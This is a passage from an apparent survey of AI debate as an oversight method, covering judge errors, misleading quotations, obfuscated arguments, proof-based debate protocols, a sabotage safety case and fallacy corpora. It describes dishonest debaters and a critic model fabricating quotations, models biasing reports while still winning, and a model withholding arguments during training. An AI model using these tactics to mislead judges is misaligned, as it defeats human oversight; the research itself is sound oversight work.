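| The honest side used its evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| The honest side didn't answer its opponent properly | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
| The judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
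| The judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |

The 2023 percentages come from about 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, so one case changes either percentage by about four points. The 2024 figures imply roughly 60 wrong debates and 100 wrong consultancies.

Missing evidence was the most common problem in all four columns. In consultancy, the dishonest adviser kept it from the judge. Khan and colleagues found that in debate, the story often contained a line that clearly refuted the dishonest debater, but the honest debater failed to quote it or repeated an old quotation instead. The judge's mistakes may be easier to fix. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first, and another whenever the judge changes sides.

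Neither team had a category for misleading readings of genuine quotations. Some of these cases may have been counted as mistaken intuitions, which the 2023 paper describes as the dishonest debater playing to a judge's false intuition. Evasion is also hard to find in the figures. In the 2024 analysis, the honest debater failed to address a question from the judge in 5% of the debates that the judge got wrong, but neither team counted how often the dishonest debater did so. The teams also didn't count unfair moves in debates that the judge got right, so the share of such moves that judges noticed can't be worked out from these analyses.

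### Genuine quotations, misleading readings

The 2023 paper includes eight full transcripts that the researchers chose because they were interesting, and 20 that they drew at random. The transcripts show how a misreading can succeed or fail, but there are too few to show how often it succeeds.

One question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells guns to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wants scapegoats for his own plans. A good quotation supports the wrong answer, that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest side replied with later passages in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and the Cubans, after their arrest, say that a Russian framed them. The judge ended up 99% confident in the right answer.

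A different judge heard a consultant defend the wrong answer with the same line. When this judge asked what evidence an opposing debater would use, the consultant mentioned the arrest but left out the planted invoice and the complaint about being framed. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something and asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but still chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

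Judges can sometimes recover lost context without an opponent. Another consultant argued that people in a story become "changelings" mainly to gain superhuman powers, and quoted a phrase about the advantages of changeling bodies. The judge used the position numbers to ask for the words that followed. The consultant's reply left a gap, so the judge asked again. According to the missing text, hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The right answer involved efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, and the judge's confidence in it rose from 60% to 90%. The researchers say that such successes were unusual in consultancy.

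Exposing a misleading quotation doesn't guarantee a win. In a debate about whether a spy had fooled a telepath called Perat, the dishonest side quoted a line saying that Perat never took his probe from the spy's mind. The honest side pointed out that, according to the text just after it, she could elude the probe without much difficulty. The judge found this context helpful and moved to 75% for the right answer. But the honest debater had also lied, apparently by claiming that a different woman had killed the spy's father. The opponent attacked this claim, the debate turned to the killing, and the judge finished 99% confident in the wrong answer.

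That result complicates the case for automatic penalties. Judges usually voted against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, though the researchers hadn't told them to punish lies. This norm should discourage lying if debaters are skilled, but the side with the right answer can lose because it lied about a secondary point.

In one randomly chosen transcript, quotations helped against burden shifting. The honest debater quoted a character who says that asteroids up to a certain size belong to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater replied that the character was lying and that her grandfather had bought the asteroid for her, then complained that the honest side couldn't find anyone else to confirm the rule. The judge asked for evidence of the lie and the purchase. The dishonest debater produced real quotations about the grandfather and a planned wedding, but none about a purchase, and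 lost. The judge didn't need a theory of burdens of proof, because only the honest side had a quotation that stated its answer.

### What an exact match leaves open

Suppose only the debaters in the patch debate can read the load test report. It reads: "In the first run, the server dropped 3% of requests. After a change of settings, it dropped none." B could misuse the report in several ways.

| B's claim | Result of the check | What is wrong |
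|---|---|---|
| The report says "the server lost user data". | No match | B invented the quotation. |
| The report says "the server dropped 3% of requests". | Match | B left out the next sentence, which says that the problem went away. |
| The report admits that in everyday use "the server dropped 3% of requests". | Match | The words "in everyday use" are B's own, and they are false. |

A can answer the selective quotation by quoting the next sentence, which the software will also verify. The false paraphrase is harder to answer, because A has to show that the first run was a simulation of heavy load. In both cases the judge depends on A to find the right passage. The human debaters in 2023 revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judge rarely saw the text around a quotation. Supplying that text also used up the honest side's quotation allowance. A better rule might let debaters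 add the sentences before and after an opponent's quotation without using up their own allowance.

Debaters can also alter a passage by joining short verified fragments with their own words. One dishonest debater in 2023 quoted a superhuman character as saying "I", added the word "would", and continued with "use your people to further my knowledge". The software verified both fragments, but the debater had replaced the word between them. The change may have been harmless, but the opponent had no chance to object because the judge stopped after one round. Requiring whole sentences would make this harder but would lengthen the quotations. The 2024 program also didn't check quotations that debaters left outside the tags, and model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions.

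Khan and colleagues tested the effect of the quotations with a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge's accuracy fell when debaters could write arguments but not use verified quotations, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher when debaters could only quote than when they could do both. Much of the remaining deception therefore seems to have been in what debaters wrote around the quotations. Many questions need an explanation of why the evidence matters, so removing the prose isn't a general solution. The researchers kept the prose because human judges find it more natural to read.

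### Quoting the opponent before replying

The software in these experiments checked debaters' quotations from the story but not their quotations of each other. A protocol could also require B to quote A before each rebuttal and have the software check the quotation against the transcript. The invented position "A says the patch can never fail" would then fail the check before the judge reads it.

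Debaters could still quote selectively. If A had written "The patch can never fail at loads this low", B could quote only the first five words. But this is easier to catch than a misleading quotation from a hidden report, because the judge can read A's whole sentence in the transcript. The protocol could also automatically display that sentence beside B's quotation.

False paraphrase is harder to prevent than false quotation, because B could quote A's standpoint in full and then add "so A would release anything that passes a test". The accurate quotation might make the distortion more convincing, as closeness to the opponent's words did in Schumann and colleagues' experiments. A strict quotation rule would also hinder fair summaries of an argument that A had spread over several turns. B could instead quote two or three passages and explain how together they express the position it attributes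 to A.

The rule does little against burden shifting, because B can accurately quote "The patch can go to the trial group" and then demand proof that the patch will never fail. Making B quote the question it is answering would help against evasion. If A's question "Which fault makes the patch unsafe?" appears directly above B's reply "What counts as load?", the judge can see that B hasn't named a fault. But B must not choose which questions to quote, or it will skip the difficult ones.

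In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten language models debated six policy motions. The prompts required debaters to begin each rebuttal with the opponent's exact claim and to address every major opposing argument. Any argument they dropped counted as conceded. Prasad and Nguyen state that quoting prevents debaters from ignoring or misrepresenting opposing points.

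Their results can't confirm this, because they used the structured prompts in every debate. They were studying overconfidence, so they varied what the models knew about their opponents and their chances of winning. Even a comparison of who won would have been hard to interpret, because the six model judges agreed unanimously in only 38.3% of debates between different models, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them. A direct test would give the same debaters the same questions with and without the rule, and have human readers count the distortions in both sets of transcripts. It would also need to check whether the rule on dropped arguments simply rewards the debater who raises the most points.

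### Training debaters to win

In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, selecting for persuasive arguments seems to have improved how models quoted. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. This makes sense because the judges were told to trust only verified text. Judges also became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

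In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went further by training the debaters. They first taught Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate transcripts from the two earlier projects. The model then debated copies of itself, and further training favoured speeches that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training, a small but statistically significant gain. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

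Part of debate's advantage came from letting the judge hear both sides. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants' cases together, each written without seeing the other. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, which suggests that rebuttals contributed fairly little. Rebuttals may matter more with stronger debaters, or in debates longer than the two rounds used here.

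The researchers report that debate training encouraged stronger and more informative arguments than consultancy training did. That doesn't establish that the debaters read quotations more faithfully, and the reward depended only on the judge's confidence. In one printed debate, two fully trained copies argue about why a family is travelling. One quotes a plan to build a community and says that the family are missionaries, while the other quotes a remark about a hundred million dollars and says that they want to make money. Each then accuses the other of misinterpreting its quotation, in almost the same words. The judge can't assess these accusations without seeing the lines around each quotation.

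Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to fabricate quotations, which an exact-match check would have exposed. The critic also falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and to reject those claims the judge would still have had to compare the solver's work with the problem.

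## Who must prove what in debate protocols built on proofs

An exact quotation gives the judge something definite to check. But a debater can sometimes detect that its opponent's argument is wrong without being able to locate the mistake, so it has no line to quote. The debate therefore needs a rule for who wins when nobody finds a flaw, and that rule works much like a burden of proof. If the critic loses by default, it has to find a flaw, whereas if the critic wins by default, the other side has to show that its whole argument is sound.

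The researchers who design these protocols don't use the term "burden of proof", so this account of who bears it is an interpretation of their rules. They work with interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it can't trust. They ask whether a true claim can always win (completeness) and whether a false one usually loses (soundness). In debate, the prover is the debater who offers an argument and the critic is the one who attacks it, and either may be dishonest.

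### An error that nobody can find

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a debater in classic debate protocols loses if it can't identify a flaw in its opponent's argument. After the human debates at OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater can exploit this rule by building a long argument that contains an error neither side can locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

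A simple example is whether RSA-2048, a very large number, has prime factors. Fast tests show that it does, but finding the factors is far too hard. The dishonest prover picks a number *X* and claims that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors.

The trick works without cryptography. To defend a false claim *F*, the prover picks a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. The prover can split each again in the same way, which gives four claims with one error among them, equally likely to be in any of the four. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

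Having more errors in the argument helps the critic only a little. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, of which 16, scattered at random, are wrong. Each round of the debate halves the number of steps, so it takes ten rounds to reach a single step. If the critic can't tell which half is worse, each choice discards about half of the remaining errors. After four rounds, on average one error is left among 64 steps, and six more rounds of guessing will probably lose it. The step that the judge finally checks is wrong only 1.6% of the time. In general, *k* errors are reduced to about one after $\log_2 k$ rounds, so doubling their number delays this by just one round.

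If the rules instead let the critic win by insisting that there is probably a mistake somewhere, a dishonest critic can defeat any long, sound argument by doubting all of it. This applies the demand "Prove it will not fail" to an entire argument. The doubt may even sound reasonable, because if the judge is 99.9% sure of each of 1,024 steps and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%.

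The judge can't easily tell the two situations apart because in both, one debater trusts a complicated argument, the other suspects an error it can't locate, and nearly every step the judge might check is correct. An honest prover could reply that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one, but it may know this only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to convey in a debate. Barnes and Christiano found that their partial trees of honest arguments had 20 to 30 claims before they were half finished. They also found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

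### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The early mathematical results on debate avoided this problem by assuming that debaters could compute anything, so an honest critic could find the error. Under that assumption, Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Cross-examination extends this result to NEXP, where a "yes" answer may need an exponentially long proof.

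Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions for which a debater can write out a complete proof that the judge can check with some random sampling.

Obfuscated arguments are a bigger obstacle than the judge's reading time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the debate, which is about 23 bits for a million gates. But the debaters have to direct the judge to the right bits, and an obfuscated argument prevents the honest debater from doing so.

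### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* addresses hidden errors by requiring the prover to write out the whole argument. At each step, the prover states the probability that a person would answer "yes" to that step's question. The two debaters then generate a random number together, which turns the probability into a yes or no that later steps build on. The critic may stop the debate at any step to dispute that step's probability. If it never does, the result of the sampled steps stands.

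The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine improves learning. The prover leaves out one study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic disputes this, human raters look at the study. The prover wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the critic wins.

The prover must give a complete argument, in which the critic must identify a specific faulty step. A critic who stops the debate over a correct step loses, which discourages vague objections. This burden is fair because the critic can see the whole argument, with nothing hidden further down the tree. The drawback is the argument's length. For the software patch, A would have to document why every part of the code works, in enough detail for a person to check any part.

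Under the main theorem, an honest prover with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest prover with a false claim wins at most 40% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. The number of human judgements depends not on the length of the argument but on a constant *K*, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final result can shift by at most *K* times that amount.

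When one wrong step can ruin the whole argument, *K* may grow with the number of steps, and the protocol then saves the judge no work. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million human judgements to settle one dispute. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, so the protocol may need far fewer in practice, but the number of judgements can still be enormous even when it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The theorem also assumes that honest debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, which the paper acknowledges may be unrealistic.

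Holland and colleagues studied this same protocol and showed that a debater can bias its reports slightly and still win. This is possible, they point out, because a reward for winning doesn't determine which of many winning arguments a debater gives. A debater can choose among them to pursue a second aim, and the reward doesn't discourage this as long as the debater keeps winning. Their check for persistent bias limits this freedom but gives the judge more work, and it covers only the strategy they studied.

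### Putting numbers on doubts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that doesn't require a complete written argument. It replaces the critic with an estimator, who states probabilities instead of pointing to errors.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely the answer "yes" is to be right.
2. The prover says whether that estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
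3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, which together imply a new probability for the original claim. The prover gains if the estimate moves in the direction it predicted, and loses if it moves the other way.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats with the estimator's probability for it.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

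The default now favors the estimator, B. Under the paper's rule, "B wins if neither player can locate a flaw" in B's probabilities. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick, the error in the next round is about 1 point. The prover gains very little because it can't show that any estimate is badly wrong.

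The estimator can't doubt everything, though. If it gives a true sub-claim a 50% chance and the honest prover takes that sub-claim to the human judge, the estimator loses half a point. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so that the estimator loses more when caught than it gained earlier.

This protection fails for arguments in which every part is essential. Suppose a conclusion needs ten sub-claims, all of them true. The estimator can assign probabilities as if exactly one sub-claim were false, with each equally likely to be the false one. The conclusion then gets a probability of zero, even though it is true. But each sub-claim gets 90%, which is only 10 points too low, so the honest prover has no large error to expose in any of them.

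Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If the conclusion depends on all of ten sub-claims, $\rho$ is 10. Their example of a more stable argument concludes that a majority of studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4.

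Suppose the patch debate involves three checks: the load test, a code review and a week of internal use. Both sides agree that passing any two is enough for release to a trial group. If A passes all three, $\rho$ is 1.5, and a 10% doubt about each check justifies at most a 15% doubt about release. If all three checks were essential, the same doubts could justify a 30% doubt about release.

### What the theorem promises

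Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it, the prover can secure a minimum reward against any estimator. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but the extra amount doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the question.

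So if training reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator responds to it, the prover answers more than $1-5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly. The conditions are demanding. With $\rho$ = 4, five levels of sub-claims and $\varepsilon$ = 1%, the theorem guarantees over 95% accuracy, but only if, for all but about two questions in a million, the prover has a stable argument it can fully answer. The computation the estimator needs in the proof also grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a round, so a review of 90 studies would have to proceed in many small steps. A trained model might need less, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

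When stability fails, the protocol rejects the prover's argument, so a true conclusion can lose because the only argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. But its safety depends on the question. Rejecting "the patch is ready" delays a release, while rejecting "the patch corrupts data" could allow a dangerous patch to be released.

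An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability with conditional probabilities, while the corrected version from July 2026 uses the separate probability of each sub-claim. Three researchers who found and fixed the error then became co-authors.

### Challenging the structure of an argument

The same three researchers and one of the original designers later simplified the protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the critic can win immediately by showing that the prover's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

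Suppose the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, and that a majority settles it. A single wrong paper would overturn the conclusion, so the critic can reject the argument without finding one. If the prover instead says that two thirds support the claim, but most of the 99 don't, then at least a quarter of the papers the prover counts as supporting must be wrong. A critic who picks one of those at random has at least a 25% chance of finding an error. Random choice works here but fails against an obfuscated argument, because that argument's conclusion can rest on a single error.

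The chance of catching a false claim is at least $1/\rho^d$ per debate, where *d* is the number of levels. For $\rho$ = 4 and five levels, that is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions would catch it with 99% probability. By comparison, a full tree with 99 sub-claims at every split has 9.5 billion end points. Unlike the 2025 theorem, this one holds for each question rather than on average, and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

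| Protocol | Default if nobody shows a flaw | What the prover owes | What the critic owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic recursive debate | The prover wins | A defence of the disputed step | A step that is wrong |
| The same with the default reversed | The critic wins | Proof that no step is wrong | Nothing |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The sampled result stands | The whole argument, with probabilities | A step with a wrong probability |
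| Prover-estimator debate | The estimator's probabilities stand | A stable argument, and evidence against the estimates | Consistent probabilities |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | The prover wins that run | A stable argument | Proof of oversensitivity, or a random pick |

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the critic and leave the entire burden of proof on a single prover. They object that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of them truthful. In one of their two settings, the conclusion must survive a small share of wrong human answers, so that the verifier need only check a random sample of the answers. The other setting doesn't require this but assumes that the answers follow a simple mathematical formula, which is hard to imagine for human judgement, so arguments that rely on human judgement still need to be robust even without a critic.

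### What must hold outside the proof

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched what else a developer would have to show before relying on such a theorem. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to show that training taught the agent to play the debate game well, that good play means mostly correct answers, that the error rate stays low during use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

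The first claim can fail in a way that matters for defaults. A model might deliberately avoid certain good counterarguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. The debate would then end without the critic showing any flaw, even though it could have found one. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out.

For the second claim, the developer needs stable arguments and human judges without serious systematic errors. In the sketch, the space for evidence of stability is blank. The researchers also warn that prover-estimator debate doesn't catch a prover that changes the meaning of a word between sub-claims, because the judge sees only one sub-claim. They hope someone will combine the protocol with cross-examination, which addresses this problem. They judge the whole argument "not that strong with current techniques".

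The last two claims limit where debate could be used. The sketch relies on continued training during use, and on a setting where a few mistakes do little harm. For the agent's final research papers, it adds a stricter default, under which the company uses a paper only if it passes all of several debates. This rule blocks more false papers but also rejects more sound ones. If a sound paper passes each debate 95% of the time, independently, it has only a 60% chance of passing ten.

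### Arguments that no machine can check

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study the same trade-off when one person questions one model. The person accepts a claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it after a failed check or when the allotted rounds run out. If each check has a 25% chance of exposing a false claim, requiring eleven successful checks brings the risk of accepting it below 5%. If the person also wrongly fails a sound step 2% of the time, a true claim passes all eleven checks 80% of the time. With a 5% chance of exposure per check, the person needs 59 checks, and a true claim passes them all 30% of the time.

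This calculation requires knowing how likely a check is to expose a false claim. That is possible for a conference schedule, because the organizer can list every requirement and pick one at random, but nobody has such a list for an ordinary argument about whether to release a patch. Zhang and colleagues also recall experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

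Informal debaters also disagree about how the steps fit together. The protocols assume a rule, accepted in advance, for deriving the conclusion from the sub-claims, such as "any two of three checks are enough". In pragma-dialectics, the parties would agree on this rule in the opening stage. If B says that a load test, a code review and internal use all miss the same kind of fault, B accepts every sub-claim but rejects the rule. This may be the best objection in the debate, and a protocol that only lets B doubt sub-claims would exclude it. The parties could debate the rule as another claim, but whether it is true would also be a matter of judgement.

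The guarantees therefore don't carry over to informal argument, but some of the rules might still help. A critic that chooses among the prover's own sub-claims can't invent a position for it, which rules out the simplest straw man. A critic that has to give a probability for each of A's three checks can't respond with "Prove it will not fail." B could answer 60% for all of them, and A could then ask the judge to examine the code review. If the review is sound, B's estimate looks bad, but the judge can't say how bad without a reliable way to measure soundness.

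## Corpora of labelled fallacies

Informal arguments rarely come with steps that a judge can sample and check, so a program that looks for unfair moves usually has to learn from examples that people have labelled. Researchers have built more than a dozen corpora of labelled fallacies since 2017. These contain few straw men and hardly ever separate burden shifting from other faults. Most also leave out the words the speaker was answering, which are needed to verify a straw man. Researchers have labelled evasion separately, in presidential interviews.

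### Six corpora compared

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition on detecting propaganda, for which six professional annotators marked passages in news articles. LOGIC (Jin and colleagues, 2022) consists mostly of short examples from quizzes and teaching websites. Goffredo and colleagues labelled transcripts of US presidential debates in 2022 and released an extended version in 2023. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) contains 200 relabelled texts from LOGIC, the presidential debates and the online forum Reddit. For *CoCoLoFa* (2024), crowdworkers wrote comments on news articles with help from a language model. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) presents FAINA, a corpus of labelled Italian tweets that includes both annotators' labels where they disagreed.

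| Corpus | Size | Straw man examples | Burden-shifting label | Opponent's words | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2020 (news) | 8,981 passages in 536 articles | Merged with two other techniques | None | Only if the article quotes them | 0.6 (gamma) |
| LOGIC (teaching material) | 2,449 examples | Within "extension fallacy" | Within "intentional fallacy" | In some short dialogues | – |
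| Presidential debates | 1,628 passages (2022), 1,989 (2023) | No label | None | In the transcript, outside the labelled passage | 0.46 to 0.60 (alpha, 2022) |
| MAFALDA (mixed) | 200 texts | 13, plus 20 of "appeal to ridicule" | None | The previous post, where available | – |
| CoCoLoFa (news comments) | 7,706 comments | No label | None | Article title and parent comment | – |
| FAINA (tweets) | 11,064 passages in 1,440 tweets | 109 | Only for unsupported claims | Only if the tweet quotes them | 0.54 (gamma); straw man 0.56 |

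Alpha, gamma and kappa all correct for chance, and gamma also allows for annotators who mark slightly different stretches of text. The figures aren't directly comparable. SemEval-2020's 0.6 also overstates agreement between annotators, because it compares each annotator with the final labels, which the annotators had helped to settle. Helwe and colleagues report that agreement on the first version of that corpus was only 0.26 before the annotators reconciled their labels.

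FAINA shows most clearly how far careful readers differ on straw men. Its two annotators spent about 380 person-hours on the corpus, including several rounds of discussion to remove mistakes. At the end, one had marked 67 straw men and the other 42. Even if all 42 matched passages among the 67, the second annotator's F1 score against the first would be only 0.77.

Straw men make up 1% of FAINA's labels, but they may be more common than such counts suggest. The original labels for MAFALDA's 200 texts included no straw men. When Helwe and his colleagues reread the texts with a longer list of fallacies, they found 13 straw men.

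### Labels that hide the move

The SemEval-2020 organizers had a label for straw men, but found so few that they merged it with whataboutism (answering a criticism by charging the critic with hypocrisy) and red herring (introducing irrelevant material), reasoning that all three divert attention from the argument. This was sensible for a competition that needed enough examples per class, but it removes a distinction that matters in AI debate. A judge can respond to a straw man by checking the opponent's words, but a red herring may be an evasion, in which case the judge should repeat the question. Even if a classifier applied the merged label correctly to every passage, the judge would not know from the label which to do.

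MAFALDA labels some misrepresentations as appeals to ridicule. Helwe and colleagues define an appeal to ridicule as making a claim look absurd by misrepresenting it, which is close to a definition of a straw man. In one example, a forum user asks whether a law degree can lead to a job in finance. Someone calls this arrogance and asks, "Why not a brain surgeon?" The annotators explain that the reply turns a modest question into the view that law students can do any job. Anyone who uses MAFALDA to test straw man detection should therefore look at both labels.

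MAFALDA has no label for burden shifting, and few cases of it would meet the dataset's definition of a fallacy, which covers only arguments whose premises don't entail their conclusion. The demand "Prove it will not fail", for example, is excluded because it has no premises or conclusion.

LOGIC includes burden shifting in its "intentional fallacy" class. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) found that this class also contains moving the goalposts and the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which a speaker protects a generalization by excluding the counterexamples. These fallacies have little in common that a program could learn.

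FAINA has 406 examples of "evading the burden of proof", but Ramponi and colleagues apply this label to any claim that the writer presents as self-evident and doesn't support. One example is a tweet asserting that Germans and Swedes censor crimes by immigrants. The writer hadn't refused to give reasons, because nobody had asked for any. In the patch debate, the label would fit A's opening line, "The patch can go to the trial group", even though B hadn't yet had a chance to question it. It wouldn't cover B's demand for proof that the patch will never fail.

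### The missing half of a straw man

One SemEval-2020 example of a straw man comes from a news article. Someone called Allen advised readers to take something seriously, "but with a large grain of salt". The journalist describes this as "Allen's more nuanced way of saying" that they shouldn't believe it.

Whether this is a straw man depends on what else Allen said. If he went on to explain which parts were probably true, the journalist has replaced a cautious view with a dismissive one. But the summary is blunt and fair if Allen went on to call the whole thing worthless. Identifying a straw man requires comparing the original statement with the account of it, and the labelled passage includes too little of the original to do that, only one sentence.

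Da San Martino and colleagues included only techniques that annotators could judge without outside sources. They left out card stacking (one-sided selection of evidence) because it would require comparing several sources. By the same standard, they should have left out most straw men, except those in passages that reproduce enough of the original. In a FAINA tweet, for example, the writer quotes a newsreader saying that migrants continue to land on Lampedusa thanks to the good weather, then asks whether "we" want a storm to get rid of them. A reader can see that the quoted sentence doesn't wish for a storm.

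Missing context affects other fallacies too. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an automated tutor and tested it on passages from the presidential debates. They note that fallacies often depend on unstated assumptions, so their tutor splits an argument into a claim, its evidence and the assumption that connects them. This can expose a missing premise, but no analysis of B's sentence alone can recover what A said.

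### Learning the phrase instead of the fault

Suppose B replies, "So you're saying the patch can never fail. No software is that reliable." This is a straw man if A said that the patch was ready for a trial group, but a fair restatement and answer if A said that nothing could make the patch fail. A classifier given only B's reply has to label it the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

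The classifier could still do well on a corpus if many of the labelled straw men begin with "so you're saying" and few fair restatements do, because the phrase alone would predict the label. The resulting score would be weak evidence of how the classifier performs in an AI debate, where both sides restate each other all the time. A protocol that made debaters write "A said that..." before every attack would put a similar phrase into every reply. And if flags reduced a debater's reward, a dishonest debater would learn to leave such phrases out. That could also make its straw men harder for people to notice, since readers in Schumann and colleagues' French experiments were less likely to accept a straw man when it contained an explicit signal of attribution.

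Giving the classifier both turns is the obvious remedy, but most corpora that include both have no straw man label. *CoCoLoFa* includes the comment that each writer was answering but has no straw man category. Argotario, an older corpus built from an online game, pairs every answer with its question. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023) lists its five fallacies, which include red herring but not straw man. LOGIC's dialogues and MAFALDA's forum posts are partial exceptions, but neither contains many clear cases.

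### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a counterargument to the text, an explanation of its reasoning and a statement of its goal before choosing a label. For a text that assumes Annie must like Starbucks because she is a girl, the model's counterargument is that tastes vary from person to person, which points to the hasty generalization. For a straw man, the most useful counterargument is that the opponent never made the claim attributed to them, and a model can't give it without knowing what the opponent said.

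Papadopulos and her colleagues put patterns for each class of fallacy in a model's prompt so that it could classify new texts without further training. To make the patterns, they first asked one model to explain why each LOGIC training example was fallacious. A second model then turned the examples and explanations into three to six patterns per class, replacing the subject matter with placeholders but keeping telltale words. One pattern for red herring describes a speaker who shifts from the original issue to an irrelevant topic.

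| Method on LOGIC | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | 49.0% | 0.37 |
| o4-mini with a list of fallacy names | 61.7% | 0.55 |
| o4-mini with extracted patterns | 72.2% | 0.66 |
| o4-mini with patterns, similar examples and explanations | 74.2% | 0.69 |

The patterns clearly help, but much of the gain over Jeong and colleagues' method may come from the model, since a plain list of fallacy names also did better than their prompts in this comparison. Current models are stronger than o4-mini and would probably raise all of these scores. For comparison, GPT-3.5 scored only 0.14 on finding and naming specific fallacies when Helwe and colleagues tested it on MAFALDA in 2023, and four human volunteers averaged 0.19 on a sample of 20 texts.

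The averages also obscure performance on the classes that matter most here. Papadopulos and colleagues divide LOGIC's 13 classes into eight with a fairly clear logical structure, such as circular reasoning, and five that depend more on meaning and context. Accuracy was 22% lower on average for the second group, which includes the extension, intentional and red herring classes. These three come closest to straw men, burden shifting and evasion, respectively. The paper describes performance on the extension and red herring classes as moderate.

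Burden shifting was the only part of its mixed class that the models classified correctly. But the researchers had to pick out the burden-shifting examples by hand, because the automatic procedure had produced no pattern for them. The closest pattern in the paper, "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven", is an argument from ignorance, which is distinct from burden shifting in pragma-dialectics.

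### An exaggeration that three models missed

One LOGIC example does contain both sides. A teaching assistant says that an assignment was harder than expected and suggests a few extra points for students who completed it. The professor objects that giving everyone a perfect score for no reason would stop students from working hard. LOGIC labels this an extension fallacy, because the professor attacks a much more generous proposal than the assistant's.

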